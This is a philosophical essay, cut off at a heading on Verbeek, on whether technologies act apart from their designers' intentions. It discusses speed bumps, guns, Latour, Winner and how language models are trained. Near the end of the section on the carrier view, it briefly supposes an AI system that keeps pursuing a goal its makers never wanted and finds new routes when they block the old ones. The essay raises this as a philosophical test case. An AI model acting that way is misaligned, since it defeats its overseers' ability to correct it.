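# Whether technologies have agency independent of their designers' intentions, and what this means for learned AI systems

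## What agency, artefact and intention mean, and how a learned system is made

Philosophers, anthropologists and sociologists have long disagreed about whether technology has agency. Some think the things people make can act on their own account, while others think everything those things seem to do is done by the people who design, own or use them. Mitcham (2014), in *Agency in Humans and in Artifacts*, divides the modern argument into three waves. Early writers held that technology can extend people's political power. The French sociologist Bruno Latour then led a move to treat people and things as equals within one network. Later critics borrowed from both and tried to give ethical agency back to people. Machines that learn from data have since become a new case for all three groups to consider.

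A driver going fifty kilometres an hour down a residential street sees a speed bump and brakes. The driver presses the pedal, and the council that ordered the bump gets the slower traffic it wanted. But the bump makes the difference, because without it the car would go by at fifty. Riis (2008), in *The Symmetry Between Bruno Latour and Martin Heidegger*, follows Latour in speaking of a police officer turned into a speed bump.

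Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city. It produces four paragraphs advising against the move, and the person turns the job down. The person made the decision. The company behind the chatbot wanted a helpful assistant, but it had no view about this job, and no employee wrote or saw the advice. We can name an official who wanted the bump to have its effect, but it is hard to say who, if anyone, gave this advice.

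### Two senses of agency

Part of the difficulty is that the word "agency" can be used very broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, there is a very broad sense in which agency is virtually everywhere, since things that enter into causal relations act on one another. We can call this causal agency. It means making a difference to what happens, and it requires no mind or goal. A speed bump has it, and so do ice on the road and a pothole that slows cars though nobody intended it to. Hardly anyone denies that artefacts have causal agency, so proving that they have it settles little.

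Intentional agency is acting for reasons, on the basis of one's own beliefs, desires or intentions. The standard account comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. "Because I was startled" explains how someone came to knock a cup off a table, but it gives no reason for doing so. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection whose first essay dates from 1963, held that such a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing fancy) and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a driver brakes because they want to spare the car's suspension and believe that braking will spare it. Davidson added that the attitude and belief must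 cause the action, since a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson thought that only a causal link could explain what it means to act because of a reason.

The same event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. For Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under some description. If I empty my cup on purpose, thinking the coffee in it is tea, spilling the coffee is my act, but it isn't if the coffee spills because you jiggle my hand.

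This rule matters for technology because it extends people's agency to results they never wanted. Alerting the prowler is still something the man did, and an unwelcome result of a machine might likewise be something its designer did unintentionally. It is harder to say how far this agency extends when a device runs for years under other people's control, and the light switch example helps little with that question.

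If we ask Anscombe's question of the bump, why it slows cars, the answer is either a cause (it jolts the axle) or a reason that belongs to the council. If we ask the chatbot why it advised against the job, it will produce a sentence in the form of a reason. Davidson's test is whether a belief and a desire in the system caused the advice. Anscombe's approach, which O'Brien calls strikingly social in *Actions and questions*, depends mainly on whether the question properly applies. Philosophers disagree about whether any artificial system could pass either test.

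### Artefacts and what they are about

On a standard definition in philosophy, an artefact is an object that someone intentionally made for a purpose, such as a speed bump. This definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces back to Aristotle, has three conditions. Someone must make the thing on purpose, which excludes potholes and the shavings a woodcarver leaves on the floor. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick picked up and thrown for a dog. And the thing must have a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when someone idly tears up paper.

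The boundaries of the term "artefact" are unclear. A path that people wear between the kitchen and the vegetable garden without meaning to may be identical to one they made on purpose. The anthropologist Dan Sperber pointed to seedless grapes, whose biological and cultural functions cannot be separated, and concluded that the social sciences have no use for the term. It is still adequate for this report. A language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) meets all three conditions, since a company produces it deliberately, from data and computation, for people to use.

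But a definition by purpose tells us only how a thing came to exist, and doesn't rule out that the thing does more than its purpose. Vaccari (2011), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, calls the view that what an artefact is depends on people's mental states "intentionalism", and complains that it gives too little weight to what artefacts do through their material make-up. The philosopher Beth Preston raises a different objection. She argues that because people form the intention to make plates only in cultures that already have plates, it makes little sense to ask whether the purpose or the function came first.

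In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, as a belief can be about icebergs. It is different from intention. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) sets out the usual distinction between two kinds. A thing has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, as many philosophers think thoughts are. It has derived intentionality if it is about something only because someone gives it that meaning. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people use them in a language to talk about him. An encyclopedia also has derived intentionality, and on this view that doesn't change if engineers load it into a computer that answers typed questions, even if a naive user feels that someone is replying.

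Their best example is a vending machine designed to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, which could be described as "quarter here now". A metal slug of the right size and weight sometimes triggers the same state, in which case the machine has made a mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins such machines could not distinguish from American quarters, the balboa coin becomes the correct input and the American quarter counts as a slug. The machine is physically unchanged, but its owners and users now have different purposes, and those purposes determine what its state means and what counts as an error.

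Dennett and Haugeland present this account partly to question it. They call the claim that no artefact could have original intentionality a persuasive theme but "not really an argument", and Dennett came to doubt that even human thoughts have original meaning. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to a later essay of Dennett's, argues that his reasoning fails for the contents of thoughts.

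A chatbot's sentences have at least derived intentionality, because they are in a language that people use. Unlike an encyclopedia entry, though, the advice about the job had no author who meant it, so whatever meaning it derives must come from the speakers of the language and the person reading, not from a designer who had that thought in mind.

### Four ways to be independent of designers' intentions

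"Independent of its designers' intentions" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them easily.

Technologies can have effects that nobody intended, though people may foresee them. A speed bump slows ambulances as well as speeding cars. No council wants to slow ambulances, but any council can foresee that a bump will do so and may build it anyway. Anscombe describes a man who pumps water into a house knowing that it will poison the people inside, and who says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If we take him at his word, he foresaw the poisoning without intending it, though Anscombe goes on to ask whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. Vaccari mentions what the historian Edward Tenner called revenge effects, where the unwanted consequences of a technology far outweigh the benefit.

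People also use artefacts in ways that no designer intended. The proper function of a plate is to hold food, but Preston notes that it does equally well under a potted plant. Vaccari writes that text messaging began as a side capability of mobile phones. Such uses still reflect someone's intention, but it is the user's rather than the designer's.

Unforeseen behaviour is a separate case, because it can still serve the designers' purpose. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, report that it produced entirely novel moves and that its play improved as its developers took human guidance away. No one could have listed those moves in advance, but they helped the program win, which is what its developers built it to do.

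Finally, a system might have goals of its own. Animals are the clearest cases. People breed and train guide dogs for a purpose, and Sperber counts domesticated animals among "biological artefacts". But when a guide dog strains towards a sandwich on the pavement, it is pursuing its own goal, which no trainer gave it. Trainers can predict this behaviour, so having a goal of one's own is different from behaving in ways nobody foresaw.

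It is much less clear whether any machine has a goal in the way the dog does. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, as when a passenger names the destination and a driverless car works out the steps. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) records that the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, speaking at a symposium in May 2026, also described the goals of AI agents as assigned from outside. Another speaker, Jeff Sebo, warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, whose own aims owe a good deal to biology and upbringing. His warning is fair, because few people would have goals of their own if goals that originated outside them didn't count.

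A technology can have one kind of independence without another, so evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. Vaccari attributes "quasi-agency" to technology, citing unpredictable histories, revenge effects and designs that become nearly impossible to replace once established. These are good evidence that intentions do not determine everything a technology does, but they give no reason to think that a technology pursues goals.

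### How a language model is made

An engineer chooses the height of a speed bump, and a crew builds it to that height. A language model is made differently, and the difference matters for all four kinds of independence.

The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable values called parameters. Modern models have billions of them. Engineers choose the network's layout and how many parameters it has, but not the parameters' values. At the start the values are random, and the network's output is gibberish.

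In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network works through an enormous body of text, broken into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris", and after "is" the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is about 2.3. Had the network given "Paris" 0.6, the penalty would have been about 0.5. The program then works out, for each parameter, how a tiny change in it would alter the penalty, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

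new value = old value − step size × slope of the penalty

It repeats this across trillions of tokens. Nobody types in the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but the parameters end up at values that make "Paris" likely in that spot. They also capture many other regularities, some of which nobody was looking for. Chai and Railton stress how generic the procedure is, since the model learns from exposure to data, without explicit guidance or rules written in advance. People choose the text, including what to filter out, as well as the penalty and the step size, and the procedure sets the parameters.

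After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, it may well add three more questions, as a page of exam problems would. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically conversations in which an assistant replies in the way they want. The arithmetic can stay the same, with only the text changing. Designers can exert their most direct control at this stage, because they can write or select an example answer word by word. But they do not write the rule by which the model will answer a question that none of the examples covers, such as the one about the job in another city.

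In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and something scores them. The score, called the reward, may come from people who compare answers, from a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Clémence Bergerot, another speaker at the symposium that Facal reports, saw rudimentary forms of agency in systems that learn this way, but pointed out that their goals come from outside and that designers limit what they can do. The word "reward" can mislead because it suggests a treat that the model is trying to get, while the reward is only a number that governs how the parameters change. We can't infer from this definition whether a model will come to aim at high scores, at something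 else or at nothing.

Designers decide what to reward, and they may write long guidelines for the raters, but they do not decide which change in the parameters will earn the reward. If two quite different sets of parameter values would score equally well, training may produce either.

After training, developers test the model, retrain it if they dislike the results, choose which version to release and usually add instructions that accompany every conversation. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that a designer gives an artefact its function simply by selecting it in the belief or hope that it will have a certain effect. By that standard, a chatbot has a function its developers gave it, even though they chose none of its parameter values. Their position is a little like that of a grape grower, who chooses which vines to propagate but does not design their genes.

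## The view that artefacts only carry human intentions

Many people hold what we can call the carrier view, that an artefact only transmits the intentions of the people who make, own or use it. On this view, a grape grower answers for the wine even without having designed the vines' genes. The most familiar expression of the view is the American National Rifle Association's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". Latour attacked the slogan, arguing that a gun changes the person holding it. Philosophers seldom argue at length for the closely related thesis that technology is morally neutral, but Heyndels names one clear exception, the American philosopher Joseph Pitt.

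### Pitt's search for the value in the bridge

In a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), Pitt argues that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. He uses "values" and "intentions" more or less interchangeably, because both motivate action. On this definition, a bridge cannot have values because it endorses nothing. But Pitt admits that winning by definition would be cheating, so he offers two further arguments.

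One argument for this view is a challenge to find the value in the artefact. Suppose someone claims that the plans for a road bridge contain the prejudice of the official who ordered it. The plans mark the bridge's height, but that is just a number, like the depth of the roadbed. We can't find the prejudice in the finished bridge either, because prejudice, unlike the stones, has no colour or weight.

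This argument would also imply that written sentences have no meaning, since weighing the ink in "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" doesn't reveal what the sentence means. But the sentence does have a meaning, which it gets from the people who use its words. A bridge might likewise have a value that it gets from people.

Pitt puts more weight on his other argument, that many people shape an artefact. Managers decide to bid for a contract, a design team argues over dozens of options, the client changes the result, and other people manufacture and sell it. All of them make decisions, and every decision involves values. If artefacts did embody values, they would embody so many that we would learn nothing from saying so. Pitt asks whether his own university's football stadium is supposed to embody the value of the president who wants prestige, the fans who are proud of the place, or the players who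 hope to turn professional.

That may be right about stadiums, but sometimes all the decisions share one aim. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, in another chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, give the example of a sea dike. The legal norms and design requirements for dikes are based on the safety of the people who live behind them, so safety is part of what a dike is for. By contrast, knife-makers do not design ordinary kitchen knives for health, even though cutting bread may be good for someone's health. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that a dike embodies the value of safety, and that a speed bump embodies traffic safety. They add that an artefact can embody a value without realising it in practice. On a racing circuit, where a bump is there to test the drivers' skill, the right response is to go over it as fast as possible.

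Van de Poel and Kroes contradict Pitt's thesis about neutrality, but someone could give up that thesis and still believe that artefacts only carry what people put into them. On Van de Poel and Kroes's account, an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can promote that value, and can do so because someone designed the artefact to. They leave open whether an artefact could embody a value in some other way, but in all the cases they describe the value still comes from a person.

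Pitt also has a practical reason for his position. He suspects that people who deny neutrality want to escape responsibility by claiming that the machine made them do it. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, Pitt holds a person responsible, either the driver for neglecting the brakes or someone else for making, fitting or inspecting them badly. This is a sensible way to investigate an accident, but he overlooks the possibility that everyone took reasonable care and the brakes failed anyway.

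### Makers' intentions and what a thing is

The theory of what artefacts are also supports this view. The standard definition gives the maker's intention a central place, and several philosophers have built on it. Lynne Rudder Baker, whom Vaccari quotes among the defenders of this approach, holds that artefacts are made to serve a given purpose. This offers a simple explanation of malfunction. A drill that won't turn is broken, even if it could serve as a paperweight, because its maker meant it to drill.

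Risto Hilpinen holds that an object is a person's artefact only if its existence depends on that person's intention to make a thing of some kind, and some of its properties depend on the content of that person's intentions.

Amie Thomasson goes further. She imagines an artisan making the first object of a new kind, say a chair. There are no earlier chairs to copy, so the artisan cannot be wrong about what chairs are like. If the artisan largely succeeds, the features the artisan intended determine what it is to be a chair. Thomasson does not think these features must include a function, since an artwork may have none. She contrasts chairs with money, which depends on people collectively treating it as money.

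Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas object that modern engineering is nothing like this workshop. Different people design a product, plan how to manufacture it, make it and use it, and they may have different ideas of what it is. Houkes and Vermaas see no clear link between any one person's intentions and the kind of thing that results. Thomasson has since accepted that an account of artefacts may have to go beyond individuals' intentions.

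Even if appealing to a group's shared intentions could repair the theory, it would help the carrier view only a little. Hilpinen requires that *some* of an artefact's properties depend on its author's intentions. The first chair can meet that condition and also injure its owner's back, which was not part of anyone's idea of a chair. So the intentions that make something a chair may not explain everything the chair does.

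### Johnson's version for computers

Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are "moral entities but not moral agents", and so are not neutral.

Johnson starts from five conditions that philosophers commonly place on action. First, there must be an agent with internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". Second, there must be an outward event, such as a movement of the body. Third, the internal state must cause the event. Fourth, the event must have an effect. Fifth, the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four without much difficulty. For example, a change in a computer's internal states may cause it to switch off a patient's life support, which harms the patient.

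Johnson thinks computers fail the first condition, and that the intending to act matters most. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman, Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom. Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but believes morality makes no sense without it. She considers the reply that some computers, such as neural networks, are not deterministic either, and answers that we have no way of knowing whether they are undetermined in the way people are.

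Johnson's answer is too weak to support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents on their own. If we cannot know whether a computer's indeterminacy resembles ours, we should suspend judgement. Her standard is also stricter than Davidson's account of intentional agency, which requires only that a belief and a desire cause the action in the right way. Someone who doubts that human freedom is undetermined could accept Davidson's account and reject hers.

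Johnson also argues, separately from her point about freedom, that computers have "intentionality", meaning that their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. A search engine turns typed words into a list of results, although no programmer specified the list for every possible query. A stick also responds to what we do with it, but nobody designed it to respond that way. The machine's intentionality therefore comes from its designer, and it has no effect until a user supplies an input. In Johnson's view, the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute to what happens through a computer.

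Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. The child's step sets it off with no further action by its designers or the soldiers who laid it, and none of them meant to kill that child. She argues that the explosion still shouldn't be treated like a rockfall, because people's intentions explain why the mine exists, why it is in that field and why it goes off under a footstep.

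Johnson then considers a program that breaks into computers across the internet, plants a worm in each and learns which methods work best. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this changes nothing important, because "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." In her view, the people involved have merely taken a risk with something they don't fully understand. She worries that if we call the program an independent agent, we will stop looking at the people who built and released it.

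Johnson has become more wary of saying that people "embed" values in machines. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) reject this description for AI. They argue that if AI means the computational artefact, values are the wrong sort of thing to add to it. If it means the whole system of machines and social arrangements, values and AI are both social, but "embedding" still misdescribes their relationship.

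### Repurposed tools

People often use artefacts for things their makers never thought of. Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, coined the term "designer fallacy" for the idea that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. He modelled the term on the "intentional fallacy", some literary critics' name for the mistake of looking for a poem's meaning in the poet's intentions. Early developers intended the typewriter for blind people and the telephone for people with poor hearing, and Ihde often used both as examples.

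Ihde's examples are a problem for the view that the maker's intention fixes what a thing is for. They are much less of a problem for the carrier view, which also counts users' intentions. A novelist using a typewriter has a purpose, even if it isn't the inventor's.

In *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, Houkes (2008) thinks that designing consists largely in working out a plan for using something and communicating it to users. He argues that this theory can accommodate creative use, lucky discoveries and users who don't read the manual. For instance, someone who props open a door with a dictionary has a plan for using it, though not the publisher's.

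Maarten Franssen also limits the designer's authority. His chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection assumes that only intentional agents act, and that normal adult humans are the only full examples we know. On his account, a knife is good if features such as its sharpness give someone who needs to cut something a reason to use it, and the designer's intentions alone don't give the knife those features.

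Franssen thinks design does count when judging whether an artefact is morally bad. An instrument of torture is bad because its designers set out to meet requirements for causing pain. Their further motives don't count, so if someone designs a harmless tool with a crime in mind, Franssen thinks designing it was wrong but the tool isn't bad. Any later use of the tool needs a separate judgement. This division is reasonable, and it means that a defender of the carrier view need not hold designers responsible for everything their artefacts are later used to do.

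### Low bridges and a tomato harvester

The political theorist Langdon Winner, in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), described two cases that test the carrier view in opposite ways.

Robert Moses, who controlled much of the public building in and around New York for decades, put bridges over Long Island's parkways that were too low for buses to pass under. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, held that Moses wanted to keep poor and black people, who depended on buses, away from the beaches. If the story is true, it suits the carrier view very well, although people often cite it as proof that artefacts are not neutral. The bridges would have kept excluding people as Moses intended long after he lost his power.

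The story may not be true. Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the authorities already barred buses and commercial traffic from parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off. In the same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a timetable for buses that did run to Jones Beach, and compared the story to an urban legend. But the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared clearances in 2017 and found that the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were about a foot lower, on average, than those on some similar parkways north of the city. His measurements make it more plausible that someone chose the height deliberately, but they are not evidence of the reason.

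Van de Poel and Kroes accept Winner's version for the sake of argument and conclude that such bridges would embody racism as an intended side-effect, but only if they could keep people from the beach. If they could not, we would have reason to condemn Moses's intentions but not the bridges.

Winner's other case had a large effect that he thought nobody had planned. Beginning in the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts tomato plants and shakes off the fruit. Ordinary tomatoes could not survive this, so plant breeders produced tougher ones with less taste. The machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. Winner reports that California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and that some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. He blamed these losses on a long process in which research,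 invention and corporate profit reinforced one another.

A defender of the carrier view can answer that having unintended effects does not make a machine an agent. A drought can ruin small farms too, and nobody thinks a drought is an agent in any interesting sense. The harvester's engineers wanted a machine that worked, and the growers who bought it wanted a cheaper harvest. We can explain the whole episode without giving the machine any aims.

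I think this reply succeeds, but only by weakening the carrier view. That view was that artefacts *only* transmit people's intentions, and no one intended the disappearance of 3,400 growers. Defenders have to fall back on the more modest claim that the only intentions at work are people's. The harvester case is consistent with that claim, but the claim is not much use for predicting what a new machine will do. A farmer in 1960 who was trying to foresee the future of small farms would have learned more from the price of the harvester than from the engineers' intentions.

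### What an artefact affords

Some philosophers have stopped looking to designers' intentions for the values in technology. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, begins by distinguishing two versions of the view that artefacts are neutral. On the strong version, artefacts are merely neutral means to people's ends. On the weak version, which he takes from Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, artefacts can affect how we should judge an action. Peterson and Spahn imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase that he believes contains an atomic bomb. If it does, ten million people die, and if it doesn't, no one is hurt. The terrorist's intention is the same in both cases, but they think the bomb's presence changes how we should judge his action.

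Tollon thinks technology can also influence what people value. Manufacturers first sold the microwave oven alongside video recorders as an advanced gadget for single men, and later as a kitchen appliance for women. The oven made frozen meals for one quick to prepare, so eating alone became more convenient and attractive.

He raises two objections to van de Poel and Kroes's account, crediting both to the philosopher Michael Klenk. The first is that designers' intentions are hard to discover, as the argument over Moses shows. The second is that if an artefact gets its value when someone designs it, it is hard to see how that value could change later.

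Tollon's alternative uses affordances, a term from ecological psychology for the possibilities of action that something offers to a particular creature. A low wall affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby. A low bridge affords passage to people in cars but not to people in buses, whatever Moses intended. An affordance exists whether or not anyone acts on it, and it can make some actions more likely than others. Almost any object affords many actions (one can hammer in a tent peg with a gun), so Tollon proposes asking whether an affordance is meaningful and grading affordances by their force. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving more forcefully than a painted sign does.

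This is a better guide to what artefacts do than the search for designers' intentions, and it easily handles the case of the harvester. But it doesn't refute the more modest carrier view. Defenders of that view can agree that the bridge makes some journeys easy and others impossible, and add that it is people who find this good or bad. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether to describe the bridge as "embodying" a value.

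### What the view has to show about machines that learn

In all these cases we can separate what people intended from what merely happened. The growers wanted cheap tomatoes, and the loss of small farms was a side-effect. This is harder with the chatbot that advised someone against a job in another city. Nobody intended that advice, but it doesn't look like a side-effect either, because it answers the question, gives reasons and is roughly the sort of thing the company wanted its product to produce.

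Johnson would say that the chatbot learned as its developers programmed it to learn. This is true of the procedure, since engineers chose the rule that adjusts the parameters and the training program followed it. But choosing the rule doesn't mean they intended what the model learned, just as choosing a textbook doesn't mean a teacher intends every conclusion a pupil draws from it.

Finding a general human purpose that covers what a machine did isn't enough to show that the machine only carries human intentions. Defenders of the carrier view could appeal to the company's broader intention to give helpful answers, since this was meant to be one. But the same reasoning would make carriers of people. An employee who talks a customer out of a bad purchase is doing what the employer wanted, which is to serve customers well, but the employee still acts on their own beliefs and intentions.

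Pointing out that people built, trained and released the system is not enough either. People also breed and train guide dogs, but a guide dog that strains towards a sandwich still wants the sandwich. To defend even the modest version of their view, its supporters need to show that a learned system's behaviour either serves aims that people gave it, as a search engine's does, or is a side-effect with no aim behind it, as when a speed bump slows an ambulance. A system that kept pursuing a goal its makers had never wanted, and found new ways to reach it when they blocked the old ones, would fit neither description.

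## The view that people and artefacts act together

Bruno Latour argued in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) that when someone acts with the help of a thing, the two make up a single actor, and that it is a mistake to ask which of them really did it. He wanted to "give activity back to objects", though he did not mean that objects have minds. He rejected the starting point of the carrier view, in which a person has an intention and a thing passes it on. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, later built a more cautious theory on Latour's idea of a single actor.

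### The gun

Latour's best-known example comes from *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), where he compares two slogans about guns.

Campaigners who want to restrict gun sales use the slogan "Guns kill people". They believe that carrying a gun changes a person, so that someone who would otherwise just have been angry may commit a crime. Latour admits that nobody believes the slogan's crudest reading, that the gun alone is responsible for the killing. He adds that every artefact has a "script", a role that its users tend to end up playing.

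The National Rifle Association's slogan, that people kill people, implies that the gun is a neutral tool. On this view, a decent owner will fire it only when that is right, and a crook would have killed anyway by messier means. Latour points out that even then the gun adds speed. The NRA can accept this, but it has to deny that the gun affects the character of the person holding it.

Latour's own answer starts with an angry man who wants to hurt someone but isn't strong enough, so he picks up a gun. There is now a new actor, man plus gun, and Latour asks what goal it will pursue. If it returns to the man's original goal, the NRA is right. If it takes on the gun's purpose, the campaigners are right. But it may also pursue a goal that neither began with, as when the man only wanted to injure but wants to kill once he has the gun in his hand. Latour calls this drift of goals "translation", and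 he thinks it changes both the man and the gun. "You are a different person with the gun in your hand", he writes, and the gun is also different when someone is aiming it from when it lay in a drawer.

The example doesn't quite fit, since many guns are made to kill. A sporting rifle would suit Latour's argument better. Its makers made it for target shooting, and its owner fetches it to frighten an intruder but decides to shoot once he is holding it.

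Latour also uses the word "goal" for two different things. He says that a gun has goals, which engineers prefer to call functions. A thing can have a function without wanting anything, but the new goal in his story is the man's desire. Davidson could describe the same event without a new actor, by saying that picking up the gun gave the man a new belief about what he could do, and perhaps a new desire, and that together they caused him to shoot.

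If a gun can change what a person intends, the carrier view is hard to defend, because the gun then helps to produce an intention rather than just passing one on. Latour gives no evidence that guns have this effect, and only studies of users could provide it.

He thinks that action in general belongs to combinations of this kind. When a chimpanzee sharpens a stick and uses it to get a banana, he says that chimp plus stick *reach* the banana, with the verb in the plural. "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies", he writes, because flying takes airports and launch pads as well as planes. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson, in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, defines the doer of a deed as whatever combination of people and things the deed requires. Hanson holds that all of them share the responsibility for it, moral as well as causal.

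Hanson's definition is too broad. A murder requires a victim, so the definition counts the victim as one of the murderers. A workable version would have to specify which of the people and things necessary for an act are part of the actor. The obvious way to decide is to ask who had the intention, but Latour wanted to drop that question.

### Doors, speed bumps and seat belts

Latour is more persuasive about particular devices. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) suggests working out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without a hinged door, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again, whereas with one they only have to push gently. But people forget to close doors, so the owner may hire a porter or fit a spring. Latour calls handing over a task in this way "delegation".

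A device that replaces a person never does quite the same job. A door with a strong spring slams, and visitors who don't expect it get bloody noses. Users have to go through quickly and keep their distance from one another. Latour calls this "prescription", meaning the behaviour that a device requires of its users. A hydraulic closer shuts gently, but it takes its energy from whoever pushes the door open. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in unaided, and people carrying furniture had trouble too, though whoever installed the closer presumably just wanted to keep the heat in.

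*A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* discusses a speed bump on a university campus. The chancellor wants drivers to slow down to avoid endangering students, but the bump makes them slow down to protect their suspension. Latour describes this as a fall from morality to force. The chancellor sees only that the cars are going slower, and that is enough for her. The bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman, stands in for an officer night and day, long after the engineers have left.

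Road engineers have many options between the officer and the bump. On a motorway, Latour once slowed down for what looked like a man in a yellow suit waving a red flag, and realised as he passed that it was a machine. The engineers could have used the flag alone, or a sign, but a bump suits them best when they don't trust drivers at all.

A defender of the carrier view can accept all this. Latour himself says that the bump is "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers", so their wishes still explain why it is there. They give up discretion, because an officer can wave an ambulance through but the bump jolts every vehicle. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) uses "delegated" in a sense much closer to the carrier view. It applies the term to AI systems that people authorise and constrain for particular purposes, and it leaves responsibility with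 those who delegate and design, whereas Latour wants people and things to share it.

The seat belt raises a different problem, because the person it restrains has already agreed to the rule. Latour accepted the seat-belt law when he got his licence, but one morning, in a bad mood, he decided to drive without his belt on. The car flashed a red light and then sounded an alarm so shrill that he gave in after twenty seconds. He asks whether the morality is in him or in the car. Later in the story, he has a mechanic disconnect the sensor, and engineers respond with a belt that straps him in as soon as he shuts the door.

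Latour concludes that sociologists who wonder what holds society together, when people are so unreliable, have overlooked artefacts. His title calls them the "missing masses", a joking reference to the matter that physicists cannot find in the universe.

The belt does show that a device need not serve what its user wants at the moment. It works like an alarm clock that someone puts across the bedroom to make themselves get up, except that other people made the arrangement. The belt does what its engineers intended, at least until the owner has a mechanic disable it. Latour stresses that the user designers have in mind may be very different from the actual user.

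### Symmetry as a method and as a claim

Latour uses one vocabulary for people and things, an approach he calls "symmetry". He calls anything that does something an "actant", whether it is a gunman, a gun or the gun lobby, and he refuses to decide in advance which actants are subjects and which are objects. He wants to do without that distinction while he describes how people and things combine. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* he denies that this means giving subjectivity to things or treating people as objects. He says he cannot start from fully formed subjects and objects, though he may end up with them.

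Understood this way, symmetry is a rule of method under which researchers don't rule out any person or thing as an actor before they investigate. It is a good rule because a researcher who assumed that doors do nothing might not have noticed the grandmother outside.

A detective's rule of suspecting everyone does not imply that everyone is guilty, but Latour sometimes writes as if his own rule established a conclusion about the world. He says purposeful action and intentionality may not be properties of objects, "but they are not properties of humans either", and he assigns them to institutions. That claim needs its own argument. Latour points out that an abandoned gunner, without gun or army, is no longer a soldier. That is true, but the gunner can still look for water on purpose. Latour would say that nobody becomes a person without tools and other people. Perhaps so, but a person could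 need a tool in order to have an intention without the tool sharing that intention.

In *Epistemological chicken* (1992), the British sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked the method itself. They discussed Latour's door closer and a study by his colleague Michel Callon of marine biologists trying to rebuild the scallop stocks of a bay in Brittany. Callon had described the biologists as negotiating with the scallops, whose larvae might or might not attach to the collectors.

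Collins and Yearley objected that scallops cannot give their own account of events, so a person has to give it for them. A sociologist can repeat what the biologists say the scallops did, but that gives back to scientists an authority over nature that sociologists had learned to question. Or the sociologist can make up an account without any training in marine biology. The same objection applies to door closers, with engineers as the experts. Either way, a human being is still speaking for the things, and people and things are treated symmetrically only in the choice of words.

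Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied that their critics could think only in terms of a single scale from nature to society, and so saw any credit given to things as a concession to scientists. Callon and Latour wanted to explain how people come to divide the world into nature and society in the first place.

This clarifies their aim but doesn't remove the difficulty. A driver can object if a sociologist gets his motives wrong, but a hinge can't object to a mistaken account of what it does. Latour's method of imagining the world without the hinge depends entirely on whoever does the imagining.

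The university could also check by removing the speed bump and timing the cars. If they went faster, that would be good evidence that the bump had been slowing them, whatever anyone had said on its behalf. This test could show that the bump makes a difference, which is causal agency, but not that it has a point of view the sociologist had failed to represent.

### Verbeek and the ultrasound scan

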